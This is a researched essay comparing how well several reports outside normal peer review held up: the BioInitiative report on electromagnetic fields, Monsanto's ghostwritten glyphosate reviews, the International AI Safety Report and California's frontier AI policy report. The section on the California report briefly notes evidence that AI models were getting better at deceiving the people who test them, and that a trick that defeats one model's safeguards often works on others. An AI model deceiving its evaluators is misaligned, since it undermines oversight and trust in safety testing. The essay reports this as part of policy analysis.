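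Most of the report's content did not appear in a journal until 2009, when *Pathophysiology* published a partly updated version in a special issue. Oberfeld wrote that this peer-reviewed issue "provided assurance of the high scientific quality" of the original. But its guest editor, Martin Blank, was one of the report's four organizers and so hardly an independent check. Even with a stricter editor, the 2009 referees could have vouched only for the text they saw, not for the 2007 version that the Parliament had already cited.

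For all this attention, the report changed few limits. Carpenter and Sage conceded in the 2012 preface that no government had made comprehensive reforms.

### What the Dutch reviewers found

The Dutch environment ministry asked the Health Council of the Netherlands, the government's scientific advisers, for an opinion on the BioInitiative Report. In a five-page letter dated 2 September 2008, titled *BioInitiative report*, the Council found that the report was "not an objective and balanced reflection" of the science and gave no grounds for changing the official view of the risks.

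The council's main complaint was that the authors had not explained how they searched for studies or why they left some out. For instance, the chapter on breast cancer dismissed several studies of exposure in people's homes because the measurements were too imprecise. The council pointed out that every study of childhood leukemia near power lines had the same weakness, and that another chapter discussed those studies at length. The breast cancer chapter also excluded some studies that had found no association.

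The update shows signs of the same uneven treatment. Its summary counts 11 of 13 studies as evidence that magnetic fields reduce the hormone melatonin, and 9 of 12 as evidence of a link between the fields and Alzheimer's disease. It finds serious deficiencies in all five negative studies and mentions none in the 20 positive ones. Elsewhere, the update openly reports that 40 of 114 new papers on radiofrequency radiation and genetic damage found no effect, but a count of papers gives careless and careful experiments equal weight.

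The council also objected that Sage's summary often went beyond the chapters, and that nobody could tell whether the other authors agreed with it. For example, within a single page of the summary, Sage notes that the World Health Organization's cancer agency classes low-frequency fields as a "possible" human carcinogen, and then concludes that there is "little doubt" that they cause childhood leukemia.

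The letter gives two examples of factual errors. Sage wrote that the information carried by electromagnetic radiation, rather than heat, seemed to cause biological changes, but low-frequency fields from power lines carry no information. She also wrote that the arrival of third-generation phone networks in the Netherlands "caused almost immediate public complaints of illness", citing a Dutch laboratory study of 2003. According to the council, complaints rose after the study was published, even where no third-generation signal was transmitted, and four later studies failed to confirm its results. Peter Zwamborn, the first author of the 2003 study, sat on the committee that wrote the letter.

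Finally, the council thought the report ignored the difference between a biological effect and damage. Bright light makes the pupils contract, which is a biological effect but does no harm. To show harm, Blackman and colleagues would need evidence that a given change leads to illness, but they only presumed this for many of the changes they listed.

The council's five-page response was too short to refute a report of more than 600 pages, and it mentioned "many other shortcomings" without listing them. But other official bodies reached similar conclusions. Germany's radiation protection office complained that the report mixed up the effects of low-frequency and high-frequency fields. The French health and safety agency found the chapters uneven, with some unbalanced or lacking any discussion of the quality of the studies, and saw conflicts of interest in several. An Australian research center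 thought the report gave no good reason to abandon the standard view. India's medical research council also found the update unbalanced, but added that the evidence could not be ignored and needed further study.

### Why a dozen readers could miss it

Sage's dozen reviewers left in some visible errors. The summary gives one estimate of brain tumor risk as 1.16, with a range of "1.08 – 1.01", which is in reverse order and does not include the estimate. It also describes one risk as both "three-fold" and 310% higher, although a 310% increase is slightly more than fourfold.

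A missing study is much harder to notice because it leaves no trace in the draft. A reviewer has to know the literature well enough to notice the absence, and experts whom the authors invite may know the same studies as the authors and share their view of them. Journal referees can also overlook missing studies. In a systematic review, the authors state in advance where they will search and which studies they will accept, so that anyone can repeat the search and ask why a paper is absent. Blackman and colleagues did not give outsiders search and selection rules to check.

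### Precaution and industry influence

The authors had expected experts to disagree with them, and the 2007 summary already contained much of their answer. Sage wrote that both sides were reading essentially the same studies but had different standards for when to act. In her view, other review bodies demanded so much proof that no evidence could ever lead to new limits. She argued that with billions of people exposed, even a small increase in risk would mean many illnesses, and waiting for certainty could lead to deaths.

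This is a reasonable argument for acting on weak evidence, and McGlade made a milder version of it, but it does not justify calling that evidence strong. A cautious government still needs to know how likely the harm is, if only to decide how much to spend on avoiding it, and it cannot judge that likelihood from a review that leaves out negative studies.

In the authors' other reply, Sage wrote that engineering societies and related commercial interests dominated the setting of standards, with little input from anyone else. Some critics of the report did have such ties. COMAR (2009), whose critique Carpenter filed in Quebec, is a committee of the IEEE, an engineering society that sets its own exposure limits. EPRI, the utilities' research institute, criticized the update. Critics of the official side have also accused a British government advisory group of omitting evidence, writing a misleading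 summary and having ties to ICNIRP.

The charge is less convincing against the Dutch council. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Exposure to electromagnetic fields* (2000) had proposed limits for low frequencies that differed in part from ICNIRP's, and the council's president called them better founded. A later panel, chaired by a member of the 2008 committee, advised against using one 5G frequency band until its health risks had been studied, according to Microwave News' *Dutch Advisory Panel Calls for Caution on 5G*. Anyone can check whether the breast cancer chapter left out negative studies, regardless of who raised the complaint.

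### Where the evidence stands

The World Health Organization's cancer agency classed radiofrequency radiation as "possibly carcinogenic" in 2011, which gave the BioInitiative authors some support, though far less than their summary claimed. A systematic review of human studies, commissioned by the WHO and published in 2024, found with moderate certainty that mobile phone use probably does not increase the risk of brain tumors. But a 2025 systematic review of animal experiments, also commissioned by the WHO, found with high certainty that radiofrequency exposure increased two kinds of tumor in male rats, one in the brain and one in the heart.

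Scientists who want stricter limits objected that the reviews left out relevant studies and pooled others that were too different to combine. Official bodies had made much the same complaints about the BioInitiative Report, but the reviews described their search methods, so their critics could be specific.

The most prominent animal evidence comes from a US government study that cost over $30 million and found "clear evidence" of cancer in rats. According to Microwave News' *A Report on Non-Ionizing Radiation*, a Japanese team that partly repeated the study reported in January 2026 that it saw no "reproducible" effect on cancer in male rats. The Japanese study was smaller, so it weakens the American result but doesn't overturn it.

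The Dutch public health institute RIVM accepts that magnetic fields may contribute to the higher rate of childhood leukemia near power lines, but finds no proof that they are the cause. This conclusion is much weaker than the BioInitiative Report's claim that there is "little doubt" the fields cause the disease.

Some researchers still think the radiofrequency limits are much too high. One analysis of the American rat data, reported by Environmental Health News, would cut them at least 200-fold to keep the added cancer risk to one in 100,000. An addendum based on Italian animal experiments would cut the limit for phone masts 4,200-fold, which is close to the BioInitiative proposal of 2007. Even if the addendum is right, the limit in BioInitiative's 2012 update would still be well over a hundred times too strict.

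## Company-written safety reviews of glyphosate

The BioInitiative authors posted their report on their own website, so anyone could see that no journal had accepted it. Monsanto, the company that developed the weedkiller Roundup, published its case in journals under other people's names. Its employees appear to have written much of a 2000 article that found Roundup safe. In 2016 a panel that Monsanto paid for published five more papers, and the authors later had to correct their disclosures of the company's role.

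Glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, kills plants by stopping them from making certain amino acids. Mammals get those amino acids from food and lack the enzyme that glyphosate blocks, so toxicologists expected it to do people little harm. By 2016, glyphosate made up about a quarter of the world's herbicide market, according to the panel's overview paper, *A review of the carcinogenic potential of glyphosate* (Sorahan, Williams and colleagues, 2016).

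### The 2000 review

Three scientists signed the 2000 article: pathologist Gary Williams of New York Medical College, toxicologist Robert Kroes of the University of Utrecht, and toxicologist Ian Munro of the consultancy Cantox. It appeared in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, a peer-reviewed journal. It reviewed existing studies and concluded that Roundup, as people used it, "does not pose a health risk to humans". The authors declared no conflicts of interest. They thanked Monsanto scientists for contributing to the exposure estimates and for "scientific support", but listed none of them as authors.

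In 2017, a lawsuit over glyphosate and non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer, made Monsanto's internal emails public. In one, an employee discussed producing a new paper with outside scientists. Monsanto could save money by writing it, he wrote, and the scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He reminded his colleagues that this was "how we handled Williams Kroes & Munro, 2000", as quoted in Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) identifies him as William Heydens. In other emails, employees praised one another for their work on the 2000 manuscript, including "writing" it.

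It is still unclear how much of the text Monsanto wrote. Heydens was recalling events from about 15 years earlier, and New York Medical College said in 2017 that it had found "no evidence" that Williams broke its rule against signing ghostwritten papers. But Heydens was writing privately to colleagues and had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and the other emails fit his account.

If Monsanto had issued the same text as a company report, readers would have known who wrote it and could have been suspicious of it. They lost that warning because the article appeared in a journal under the names of three outside authors. Referees could hardly have supplied the warning, because they had only the authors' word on who wrote the article.

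### Twenty-five years of citations

Alexander Kaurov, a researcher at Victoria University of Wellington, and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, traced the review's influence in *The afterlife of a ghost-written paper* (2025). They looked at academic articles, government documents and Wikipedia's editing history. They summarized the results in *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025), published in Undark.

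The review was among the top 0.1% most cited academic works on glyphosate. Retraction Watch reports 614 citations in the Web of Science database, while the paper's defenders put the count above 1,200. Dozens of government documents also cited it, according to WDET's *How a fake study shaped 25 years of pesticide policy* (2026). Most citations included no caveat, even after 2017, according to a study abstract quoted on Marion Nestle's food policy blog (2025).

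Government agencies treated the review as independent expertise. In 2011 the Canadian Forest Service cited it in answer to a question about cancer, and added that such reviews by qualified toxicologists were "the most credible and reliable sources of information". The Forest Service could not have known about the emails, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and New Zealand's health service cited the review without caveats after the emails came out.

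On Wikipedia, several editors tried to add a note about the ghostwriting, but more senior editors kept it out. They argued that the review had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, which had never retracted it. They took the lack of a retraction as a sign of the journal's continued approval, but the journal had never considered retracting the review. Martin van den Berg, one of the journal's two editors-in-chief, told Retraction Watch that the 2025 request from Kaurov and Oreskes was the first complaint he had received.

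These figures measure how widely people cited the review, not how much it changed their decisions. An agency that cites a paper as one of 50 might have reached the same decision without it.

### The retraction

Kaurov and Oreskes wrote to the journal on 25 July 2025. The editors investigated for a month, and van den Berg's retraction notice, more than 1,000 words long, appeared in November. Most of his reasons concerned authorship. Monsanto employees had apparently helped write the article without credit, so nobody could tell which parts were theirs or how much they had shaped the conclusions. The authors might also have taken undisclosed payments from Monsanto. Van den Berg wrote to Williams, the only surviving author, but got no reply.

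His other main objection was scientific. The review relied entirely on unpublished Monsanto studies to conclude that glyphosate did not cause cancer, although other companies had run long-term animal studies by then.

Van den Berg thought the journal could have retracted the paper in 2017. The retraction took eight more years even though the emails were already public, which suggests that journals are poor at noticing such problems unless somebody files a complaint. Most ghostwriting probably never prompts one. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor, told AFP he was sure the literature held many such papers, but that they were "very difficult to unearth" without litigation.

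### A panel to answer the cancer agency

In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), classed glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". It found limited evidence in people and sufficient evidence in animals. IARC judges whether a substance can cause cancer, not how likely it is to do so at the doses people receive. It considers only publicly available studies.

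Monsanto responded by paying Intertek, a consultancy in Ontario, to recruit review panels on exposure, epidemiology, animal studies and genetic damage. Intertek was the new name of Cantox, where Munro had worked when he signed the 2000 review. Williams sat on two of the panels. The overview paper lists 15 outside experts and one Intertek employee, Ashley Roberts, who ran the meetings. The experts met for two days in August 2015. Their five papers came out in September 2016 in a supplement to the journal *Critical Reviews in Toxicology*, whose title described it as "An Independent Review". Intertek sponsored the supplement with Monsanto's money.

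Sorahan and colleagues concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people. Some of their arguments deserve an answer whoever paid for them:

- Most studies of lymphoma had asked patients and healthy people to recall which pesticides they had used. Many of these studies linked almost every pesticide to cancer, which suggests that the patients remembered their exposure differently. The panel trusted only a study that had questioned more than 50,000 licensed pesticide users before following their health, and it found no link.
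- IARC had relied on one mouse study for its finding on kidney tumors and left out three others.
- Researchers who test many tumor types in both sexes of two species will find some increases by chance. One estimate puts the rate of false positives at 7 to 8% per set of studies.

The same paper also contains a circular argument. It lists the 2000 article among reviews that had found glyphosate safe, alongside assessments by regulators in the United States, Canada and Europe. Williams was an author of both papers, so he was citing his own earlier review as support.

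### What the authors declared

The journal's editor chose nine referees for the overview paper, far more than usual. The authors called the referees' comments extensive and very helpful. In the paper's long declaration of interests, 12 of the 16 authors reported past work connected with Monsanto or another pesticide maker. By ordinary standards, this was thorough refereeing and a frank disclosure.

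But parts of the declaration were untrue. In 2017 the journal received two requests, based on Monsanto's internal documents, to retract the papers, and it investigated. The authors then issued a correction, listed under Williams, Aardema and colleagues, which differs from the original in several places.

| | Declaration of 2016 | Correction of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Review of drafts | No Monsanto employee reviewed the manuscripts before submission | Heydens of Monsanto reviewed a draft and the final manuscript of the overview paper, and suggested wording changes |
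| Payment | Intertek engaged the panelists | Monsanto paid two of them, John Acquavella and Larry Kier, under existing contracts |
| Contact | Monsanto did not contact the panelists directly | Monsanto employed Kier as a consultant to support the panel |
| Kier's role | Member of the genetic damage panel | Became a member after the final draft of its report |

Heydens, who read the drafts, had suggested in an email that outside scientists could sign what Monsanto wrote. He proposed Kier, Helmut Greim and David Kirkland as possible names, and all three ended up on the panel. The authors maintain that their conclusions were theirs alone and that Heydens did not comment on them. That may be true, and nothing in the correction shows that he wrote the paper. But they had denied that anyone at Monsanto had reviewed it, and they admitted otherwise only after the journal pressed them.

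In September 2018, *Critical Reviews in Toxicology* published an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of doubts about a paper without withdrawing it. According to the notice, *An Independent Review of the Carcinogenic Potential of Glyphosate* (2018), the authors had agreed on corrections for only three of the five papers. In a later notice with the same title, the journal reported that all five now had corrections, some of which contradicted the original statements, and that it had still received no adequate explanation. The journal did not retract the papers or change the word "independent" in the supplement's title.

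### Sponsorship and favorable conclusions

Even when a company's funding is public, readers have to decide how much to discount the result. The best evidence on this comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and others, 2017) compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. It pooled earlier comparisons from 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

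Sponsored studies were 1.34 times as likely as other studies to reach a conclusion that favored the sponsor's product (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies favored the product, about two thirds of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked.

Standard checks for bias did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of these checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who got which treatment. However, their conclusions matched their results less often. Some of the bias may therefore enter when authors interpret the data, and a review article like the one on Roundup is mostly interpretation.

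These averages are a weak guide to any single study. If sponsorship causes the whole difference in conclusions, about a quarter of the favorable conclusions in sponsored studies (34 of every 134) are due to the sponsor, with a confidence interval of 16% to 34%. Nobody can tell from the funding alone whether a given paper is one of them. The true share could also be smaller, since companies may invest in products that they already expect to do well.

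Applying the figures to glyphosate requires a further assumption, because Lundh and others did not cover pesticides. The most relevant result for a pesticide is the one on harms, which pooled only four papers. Sponsored studies were 1.37 times as likely as other studies to report favorable results on harms, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so the real effect could be large or go in the opposite direction.

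A later study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, looked at 409 trials with industry funding. The results favored the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those that also had other funders. The other funders may have had a restraining influence, or they may have chosen to support different kinds of trials.

A reader can make a rough allowance for sponsorship only if the paper discloses it. Readers of the 2016 papers knew that Monsanto had paid and could discount the conclusions somewhat, but they had no reason to suspect that the company had also suggested changes to the text. Readers of the 2000 review had even less information about the company's role.

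### The company and its defenders

Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, denies that the 2000 review was ghostwritten. It says Monsanto's role "did not rise to the level of authorship", according to ConsumerAffairs' *Fresh controversy about the active ingredient in Roundup*, and that the acknowledgments disclosed it. The acknowledgments mention Monsanto's help with exposure estimates and "many other discussions", but do not mention any help with the writing.

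In 2026, 66 researchers published a longer defense and asked the journal to reverse the retraction. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argued that van den Berg had identified no scientific error. They also argued that Monsanto could not have shared the missing animal studies, because these were unpublished and belonged to its competitors, and that the 2000 article had disclosed the gap. They seem to be right that the studies were confidential. The 2016 panel's reference list describes a 1993 rat study by one of the laboratories in question as an unpublished report for another manufacturer. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the article omitted inconvenient studies, but it does not address who wrote the article.

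Borgert and colleagues also argued that later reviewers had seen all the studies and reached the same conclusion. They counted the 2016 panel among these reviewers and called it independent. Three of its members, Greim, Colin Berry and Keith Solomon, signed the editorial, as did Roger McClellan, who edited *Critical Reviews in Toxicology* when it published the panel's papers.

Another of their examples is a 2015 review of 14 rodent studies by Greim and others. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports that the publisher, Taylor & Francis, is investigating the review for possible ghostwriting, along with a 2013 paper by Kier and Kirkland. Kirkland said that his paper "was not ghostwritten", and one of Greim's co-authors stood by the review. Bayer called the allegations "absurd" and pointed out that the Greim paper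 named a Monsanto employee as an author. It also objected that one of the people asking for retraction, Jason MacLean, had been an expert witness for plaintiffs suing over glyphosate. That is a real conflict of interest, but it does not change what the emails contain.

Van den Berg refused to reverse the retraction. He had followed guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics, which allow an editor to retract a paper after losing confidence in its integrity, even without proof of fraud. Readers of a review article have to trust its authors to select and judge other people's studies, so the authors' identities matter a great deal.

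The defenders' best argument is that the main regulators examine the original studies and do not rely on reviews. Borgert and colleagues make this argument, and report that the European Food Safety Authority decided in 2017 that ghostwriting of the 2000 review would not have changed its own assessment. The largest agencies probably do work this way, but they have not ignored company-linked reviews. In 2018 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited both papers that Taylor & Francis is now investigating. Many of the original animal studies also came from manufacturers, which had to test their products to get them approved.

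### Whether glyphosate causes cancer

The retraction cannot settle this question, and van den Berg said it implied no position either way. The retracted paper summarized other studies, and withdrawing it does not change their quality. But the retraction did remove one apparently independent review from the long list of those that found glyphosate safe.

The EPA still considers glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer in people, though a federal appeals court ordered it to reconsider an earlier finding to that effect. A joint panel of the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency concluded in 2016 that glyphosate in food was unlikely to cause cancer. This does not strictly contradict IARC, since the panel judged the risk from the amounts people eat. But a more recent study found that low doses of glyphosate-based weedkillers caused leukemia in rats.

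US officials said in September 2026 that they were expanding their review of glyphosate, according to *EPA and HHS Teaming Up on Expanded Review of Glyphosate Weedkiller Safety* (Gillam, 2026). The Department of Health and Human Services, which joined the EPA in the review, has its own conflict of interest because its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., was co-counsel for plaintiffs in a lawsuit against Monsanto. In November one of the department's institutes published three documents on glyphosate, and Kennedy's allies said they contained new data that would force the government to restrict it. In the blog post *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer*, the science blogger Health Nerd (2026) found no new data in the documents and little support for a link with cancer.

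## Two government-commissioned reports on AI: the International AI Safety Report and the California report

Governments that want to regulate AI have limited evidence to consult, so the United Kingdom and California each asked academics to gather it. The *International AI Safety Report*, which the UK commissioned, summarizes research on the risks of AI and makes no policy recommendations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, proposes principles for laws on the most capable models, and parts of it entered state law within four months. No journal refereed either report, but each had far more reviewers than a journal article normally gets.

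### Writers, nominees and reviewers

The UK announced the international report at the AI Safety Summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It chose Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, as chair, according to the UK government's web notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024). Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, a full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. Most of the administrative staff work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The UK agreed with the other countries to keep providing staff until the project finds a permanent international home (UK government, 2025).

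The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report. Bengio appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. Each country that attended the Bletchley summit nominates one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. Bengio chairs the panel, which meets at least twice. Nominees can be government officials, such as Canada's chief science advisor, Mona Nemer, who is named in the UK government's membership list, *International AI Safety Report*.

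The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), had more than 30 writers, mostly from universities and nonprofits. Outside specialists read early drafts. A combined draft then went to the panel, 24 senior advisers, about 30 civil society groups and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies could comment on a report about their own products, but the writers decided which comments to accept. None of the writers listed an AI developer as an employer.

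The published lists of reviewers are helpful but incomplete. NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, appears under civil society. The lists include another 71 people as "informal reviewers" but don't give their employers. These reviewers include James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, and Dan Lahav, a founder of Irregular, the security company with a commercial interest in RAND's list of AI security priorities.

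The size of the group is also easy to misread. The press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) credits more than 100 independent experts as authors, but that number includes the panel and the advisers, who only gave feedback. The think tank summary *International AI Safety Report 2026* (BISI, 2026) describes nominees from more than 30 countries, plus international organizations, while Bengio and colleagues list 29 countries and three organizations. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, is not on the list.

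### The final say

The 2024 rules gave Bengio the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording. If the panel could not agree, he decided, and members who still objected could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The rules covered only the first report and called for an update before any later ones, but in July 2025 the government's web notice still described the option to record dissent. The 2026 edition gives the writers a larger role, stating that they "jointly had full discretion" over the content under Bengio's leadership and that he has "ultimate responsibility".

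No government or company can block a sentence in either report. By contrast, the member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, approve its summary for policymakers line by line. This gives them a stake in the result but also a chance to soften it.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested an intermediate arrangement for a UN panel on AI. To win political support, it would let an advisory council change a report's wording if two thirds of its members approved each amendment. Such a council could overrule a chair who was wrong, but it could also remove a finding that two thirds of its members disliked. For a summary of scientific evidence, Bengio's arrangement seems better, provided that outsiders can see what he overruled.

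At present, readers mostly can't see how the writers responded to reviewers' objections. The 2024 rules require an "open and publicly known" process, but not the publication of reviewers' comments or the writers' replies. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report names the reviewers and says that the writers took up feedback "where appropriate". Contributors to the 2025 edition wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", as quoted in GRIP's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key*. The admission is welcome, but readers still can't tell which objections Bengio heard and rejected.

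The IPCC publishes the comments on its drafts together with the authors' replies, so a specialist who doubts a paragraph can look up who questioned it and how the authors responded. The IPCC's 2007 assessment drew more than 90,000 comments, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC in for change of climate*.

### The glaciers and the year 2035

Even so, the 2007 assessment contained a famous mistake. It put the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" at "very high" if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The Hindu reports that the authors took this claim from a 2005 report by the conservation group World Wide Fund for Nature (WWF). According to The Independent, some of these glaciers are hundreds of meters thick and would have had to melt about 25 times faster than expected to vanish by 2035.

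Graham Cogley, a geographer at Trent University in Canada, helped trace the claim to its origins. One was a *New Scientist* news story about a study that had not yet appeared, according to MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010). The IPCC's rules allowed authors to cite grey literature where no refereed data existed, as long as they checked it carefully, which they had not done here. Few people noticed the error until November 2009, when scientists discussing a new glacier study looked into the claim. The IPCC admitted it in January 2010.

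Accounts differ on whether anyone objected to the claim beforehand. MIT Technology Review reported that it went unchallenged through several rounds of review, but Deccan Herald (2010) reported that a later inquiry blamed the error partly on a failure to take experts' review comments into account. The inquiry is probably more reliable because it examined the review process itself. The IPCC publishes the review comments, so readers can check the inquiry's finding.

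The IPCC's chairman and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, had jointly requested that inquiry, according to an IPCC meeting paper. They assigned it to the InterAcademy Council, an organization of the world's science academies. Like the Lewis committee on reactor safety, the council criticized the body that had requested its review. Its criticisms included the IPCC's slow response to the error, according to Skeptical Science, a climate science website.

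The council's report of August 2010 found that technical reports, conference papers and unpublished data were often relevant. The council did not want to ban such grey literature, but it asked for clearer rules and stricter enforcement so that unrefereed sources would be "adequately evaluated and appropriately flagged", according to Scientific American.

A ban on sources that had not been peer reviewed would have severely hampered parts of the IPCC's work. According to Down To Earth, the council examined 14,000 references in the previous assessment and found that 16% of those on the physical climate had not been peer reviewed, compared with 41% on the impacts of climate change and 64% on ways to limit it. The glacier claim came from the volume on impacts. Physicists publish in journals, but much of the knowledge about dams, crops and energy prices is in government and company reports.

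### Preprints and company papers

AI research relies even more on unrefereed work. Under the 2024 rules, writers should cite only high-quality sources, but "not all sources used will be peer-reviewed" because the field moves so fast. The 2026 edition has 1,451 references, according to BISI. Nobody seems to have published how many are preprints or company documents.

About half of the first 100 references are preprints, and only about a quarter are articles in refereed journals, conference proceedings or scholarly books. Asterisks mark 45 of the 100 as "industry-affiliated", meaning that an AI company published the work or employed more than half of its authors. These references come from the opening chapter, which lists the companies' own models, so the industry share is probably lower in later chapters. Some of the works cited as preprints later passed peer review. For instance, a well-known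 2014 paper on machine translation appeared at a refereed conference the next year.

The asterisk is a good idea, and roughly what the InterAcademy Council had in mind, but it is missing from some references that meet the report's own definition. These include the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models; OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models with human feedback; and the paper on AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of molecules. All three went through peer review at a conference or journal, so the writers may in practice have reserved the asterisk for unrefereed company work. A reader who trusted the stated definition would underestimate how much of the evidence comes from industry.

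The asterisk also applies only to companies. The first hundred or so references include, without an asterisk, an index that grades AI companies on safety. The index is by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models. The WWF report on glaciers would not have had an asterisk either. A campaign group can have as strong an interest in a finding as a company does, so flagging only companies gives campaign groups a small advantage.

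Referees could not have fixed all of these problems. The International AI Safety Report stopped collecting evidence in December 2025 and was published in early February 2026, so it would have contained little about models released in 2025 if it had used only journal articles. Much of its information about safety testing comes from the developers because nobody else had the access to do the tests. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, credited the project with accomplishing "a great deal in a short time", and slower reviewing would have reduced how much it could do in that time.

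### The governor's request

The California report followed Governor Newsom's veto in September 2024 of SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. That same month, he asked three academics to help the state develop its own approach: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), whose 23 authors took no position on any particular bill.

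The California report was posted as a draft in March 2025. It named 24 experts who had reviewed the draft, including Bengio. Eleven of the 24 came from Berkeley or Stanford, where Chayes and Li work, and four of those came from the college that Chayes runs. None of the reviewers could have blocked publication. Anyone could also comment through an online form, and more than 60 people and organizations did. Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of the comments.

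The final version, dated 17 June, has a section on what the commenters objected to and what the authors changed. The draft drew lessons from tobacco and oil companies that had hidden what they knew about the harm their products did. Some commenters thought this unfair to AI companies, which publish safety reports and invite outsiders to attack their models. The final version keeps both cases but includes a disclaimer that the authors do not mean to equate the industries' motives.

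Other comments led to more visible changes:

- The authors added evidence, some of it only weeks old, that models were getting better at helping novices with biological weapons and at deceiving the people who test them.
- They discussed whether forcing companies to disclose information might violate the First Amendment.
- They wrote more about protecting whistleblowers who are not employees.
- They argued more strongly against deciding which models to regulate by computing power alone. Commenters had been split on this, with some calling such thresholds necessary and others nearly useless.

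The authors also admitted that they still disagreed with many of the critiques. The form had promised respondents privacy, so the authors did not publish the comments or write the point-by-point replies that authors write for a journal, though some respondents published their own comments. A summary by the people being criticized is weaker than the IPCC's full record, but it includes more about what reviewers disliked than the 2026 international report does.

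### Outside assessment in the California report

Bommasani and colleagues wanted the state to "trust but verify" the developers. They argued that developers know their models best but cannot find every risk alone, and that outside assessors have three advantages. Thousands of people are willing to test models, far more than any company could hire. They come from more countries and professions than a company's staff, so they notice different problems. They also have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. This strict definition of a third party excludes contractors that the developer hires to test a model.

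The main obstacle was legal, because many companies' terms of service forbid the kind of probing that safety research needs. A researcher who reports a flaw risks losing access or being sued. More than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a safe harbor, a promise by companies not to punish good-faith research. The authors supported the idea and compared it with the protection security researchers already have. In return, researchers would warn the developer before publishing a flaw. Other developers may need a warning too, since a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

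The authors also said a developer should disclose how long outside testers had, how deep their access went, whether it paid them, and whether it limited what they could publish. Their example was FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems on which OpenAI had reported an impressive score for its o3 model. OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see most of them, but the public learned this only when OpenAI announced the score.

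### From the report to SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The legislature praised the working group's principles in the act's opening findings. State senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored the bill and had also written SB 1047, added most of the disclosure requirements after the final report came out.

| Subject | California report | SB 53 |
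|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Developers should disclose risks and how they reduce them | Large developers must publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model |
| Outside assessment | Essential, with a safe harbor for researchers | Large developers must disclose how they use outside assessors, but need not use any; no safe harbor |
| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting contractors as well as employees | Protects employees whose job is to assess or manage safety risks |
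| Incidents | Developers must report, users may | Developers must report critical safety incidents to a state office, and the public may |
| Which developers | Do not rely on computing power alone, and avoid ordinary measures of company size | Applies above 10²⁶ training operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |

The law matches the California report most closely on incident reporting. The report recommended mandatory reports from developers, voluntary reports from users and a narrow initial definition of an incident, and the law has all three. The report deserves less credit on whistleblowers, because Wiener's bill already protected them before the draft report came out.

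The law is much weaker than the report on outside assessment. A summer 2025 version of the bill would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but the legislature dropped this requirement before the final vote. A developer can now comply by disclosing that no outsider assessed its model, though some other laws do require audits. The law's threshold is also an odd compromise. It uses computing power and revenue, and Bommasani and colleagues had warned against both, though they objected to computing power mainly as the only test. They had pointed out that DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, had built a highly influential model. A revenue test could exempt such a company from the heavier duties.

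### Who the experts were

The strongest criticism of the California report concerns possible conflicts of interest. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 before Newsom vetoed it and chose her to advise him. She had also co-founded World Labs, an AI company. Percy Liang, one of the senior advisers, had co-founded Together AI, which sells computing services for AI models. The report gives only Stanford as their affiliation, and its opening pages have no statement of interests. RAND's paper on AI security handled this much better by disclosing which recommendations could make its authors money.

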